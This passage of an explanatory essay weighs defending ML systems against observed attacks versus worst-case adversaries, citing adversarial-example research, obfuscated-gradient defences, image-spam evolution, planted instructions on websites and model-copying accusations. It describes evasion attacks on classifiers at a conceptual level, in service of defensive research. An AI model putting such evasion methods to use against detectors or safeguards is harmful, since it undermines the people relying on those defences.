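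Defenders can try to improve coverage by buying more feeds. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a finding that they use 7.7 providers on average, which is expensive and produces many false alarms. Customers don't seem to put much pressure on vendors to measure what their feeds miss. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds and found that they judged the feeds mostly by informal impressions. SANS, a security training organisation that hosted a talk by two of the researchers, says these buyers seemed to care more about saving their analysts' time than about coverage.

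### The case for defending against observed attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security is a matter of economics. Any attack will succeed if the attacker spends enough, so a defence works by making the attack more expensive, and the defence has costs of its own. Attackers will choose the cheapest method that works, so a sensible company will defend against the likeliest attacks first, and observed attacks are the best guide to which those are. The researchers quote Konstantin Berlin of Sophos, who asked why his company should prioritise calculated inputs when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past its detectors.

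They also argue that academic research gives companies little help in choosing which attacks to defend against. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63 per cent used images and only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real system. According to their conference slides, three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's time.

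Some attacks in the literature also require an attacker who could hardly exist. Eykholt and colleagues examine a 2023 paper in which a nurse or doctor hides improper access to patients' records from a detection model. The attacker needs to know the model's parameters and much of the hospital's access log. Even 30 per cent of one week's log is nearly 25,000 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of roughly 140. A hospital IT worker might know both the parameters and the log, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

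Raff and colleagues turn the economic argument into a calculation. A robust model, meaning one trained to resist calculated inputs, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary ones. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as anything else. The expected cost per input is then:

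ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

robust model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

If mistakes on attacks and on ordinary inputs are equally harmful, the robust and ordinary models are equally good when *z* = *pA*, where *z* is the accuracy lost by making the model robust, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks and *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and receives one attack in every 100 inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the extra computation for training, which can be 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount.

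Eykholt and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier identified 93.1 per cent of normal pictures correctly, but only 2.3 per cent of pictures altered with gradients. Their robust classifier identified 82.6 and 51.6 per cent correctly. It lost 10.5 points on normal pictures and gained 49.3 on attacked ones, so if errors on both kinds are equally harmful, it would be the better choice only when more than about one picture in six is an attack. No public evidence suggests that calculated inputs are anywhere near that common.

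The result is very different if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, because the robust model is then better once about one picture in 470 is an attack. Raff and colleagues accept this, noting that a fraudulent loan that disappears abroad can cost orders of magnitude more than an honest customer's default. But a lack of reports doesn't reveal *p* when attacks are hard to see. The calculation is more convincing for a company that can audit a random sample of its model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend, because the audit shows how large *p* could be.

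They still recommend considering robust models for governments, banks, and companies whose models are built into other companies' software. An antivirus company, for example, has to give its detector to the public, so attackers can take it apart on their own computers.

For everyone else, the cheaper measures are mostly ordinary security. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) reported from his work with Microsoft's red team that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for machine-learning systems. He also co-wrote the position paper.

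### The case for preparing before attackers arrive

Other researchers think that a defence designed around past attacks will fail as soon as somebody tries to beat it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, follow Kerckhoffs' principle from nineteenth-century cryptography and advise testing a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it except a small replaceable secret, such as a key. They see no reason to study attackers who are unaware of the defence, because stopping them doesn't show whether it will still work once they find out about it.

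They had good reason to be strict. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Many seemed to work only because they made gradients hard to calculate, and attacks designed to get around this broke six of the nine completely and one partially.

The argument for worst-case testing doesn't always depend on an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 is about 0.001. A deliberate search might find it quickly. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), which Carlini also co-wrote, gives the example of a self-driving car, whose worst-case behaviour may be worth knowing even if nobody believes that an attacker would try to crash it. A lack of reported attacks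 doesn't weaken this reason for the research, and Raff and colleagues agree that the research has scientific value whether or not attacks occur.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) argues from the history of spam that reacting to attacks is not enough. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside pictures, which text filters couldn't read. Filter makers responded by storing fingerprints of known spam pictures and using software that reads text in images. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures so that the software couldn't read them, and filter makers trained new models on visual features. Biggio and Roli argue that a company that only reacts is unprotected against each new trick until it has seen it. They want designers to imagine likely attackers, simulate their attacks and add any necessary defences before releasing the product.

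### How each side answers the other

The history of image spam supports both sides. Spammers changed methods whenever an easy one stopped working, so one year's attacks were a poor guide to the next year's. But each new method was also easy, such as putting text in a picture or adding noise to it with ordinary graphics software. People who want priorities based on observed attacks can therefore accept that attackers adapt and still doubt that they will soon start calculating gradients. Raff and colleagues nevertheless accept that if a company improves only its standard security and its models' accuracy, an adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". They recommend putting robustness on a long-term plan but don't say how long.

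Reacting to attacks can also be a reasonable strategy. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) argues for planning ahead, which forces attackers to use more time and skill to find each new weakness. But it concedes in a footnote that in certain abstract models, a defender who keeps learning from attacks can compete with one who plans ahead. The defender has to survive the attacks to learn from them, so this approach suits spam filtering, where each missed message does little harm and the next attempt arrives within seconds. A bank that could lose its reserves in a single fraud, or a government whose secrets could be permanently exposed by one leak, can't learn in the same way.

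A narrower disagreement is whether defences that stop only weak attackers are worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in them, because attackers with limited knowledge are the most common. Eykholt and colleagues say that reviewers now expect a new defence to be almost perfect, and that this discourages work on cheap measures that would slow attackers down and give defenders time to respond. Carlini and colleagues would say that such a defence is a bare minimum, since attackers may learn about it the following week. Which side is right depends on how quickly real attackers learn. The visitors who sent sums to a decoy that gave the same answer to everything didn't seem to learn quickly, but Alibaba moved its requests to new accounts when Anthropic closed the old ones.

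Researchers who study worst-case attacks have also criticised their own field for studying the wrong systems. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and urged colleagues to attack real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, under realistic threat models. Apruzzese and colleagues later made similar recommendations. The remaining dispute is mostly about what companies should pay for, and much less about what academics should study.

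### Which evidence bears on which dispute

People who argue about a particular attack often disagree about several different things at once, and no single source can answer them all.

The easiest question to settle is whether anybody has ever used the attack. One well-documented incident is enough, as the tax fraud in Shanghai is for prepared video and the thefts from Azure customers are for stolen keys. The incident has to involve a real adversary, so exercises don't count. A new incident can change the answer from no to yes at any time, and the answer then stays yes.

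Measuring how common an attack is requires a count and a known total. The search of Common Crawl is good evidence because it has both, and it found planted instructions on about one website in 87,000. Incident repositories and vendors' totals of blocked attacks can't provide such a rate. Threat feeds also overlap poorly, which is a reason to distrust any frequency based on a single vendor.

Only victims' records or tests on the real system can show whether an attack succeeds. Laboratory success rates are often too high. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites papers that report more than 95 per cent success against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries, then shows that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services and attributes this to common mistakes in the research. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with realistic, imperfect knowledge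 succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those with full knowledge. A 33 per cent success rate is still enough for a criminal who can try again, so these results justify correcting the estimates but not ignoring the attacks.

Attackers who got caught show only the minimum that the strongest attacker can do. Exercises are more useful because they show what skilled people can do with a known amount of time and access. Biggio and Roli recommend tests in which the attacker knows the whole system, to estimate the most damage any attacker could do, but that estimate depends on the testers' skill. An intelligence agency may also gain full knowledge of a model by stealing it, so defenders can't safely assume that outsiders lack its parameters.

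Predicting next year's attacks is hardest, and forecasters have erred in both directions. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Nothing in the public record comes close to that share. Raff and colleagues made the opposite mistake about model theft, calling it unrealistic for most attackers because building a model should be easier than copying one and the copy would always be behind the original. Four months after their paper appeared at a conference, Anthropic accused three companies of copying Claude. Even a slightly worse copy could be a great improvement for a developer a year behind the leaders.

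Prices and tools are probably better early signs of new attacks than published incidents or academic success rates. Biggio and Roli note that phishing kits let people with little skill run attacks that had once needed an expert. Glaze similarly let artists with little technical skill use gradients. If criminals began paying for a program that calculated changes to get past a particular bank's face check, the bank would have good reason to test its defences against such changes, even before anyone reported a theft.
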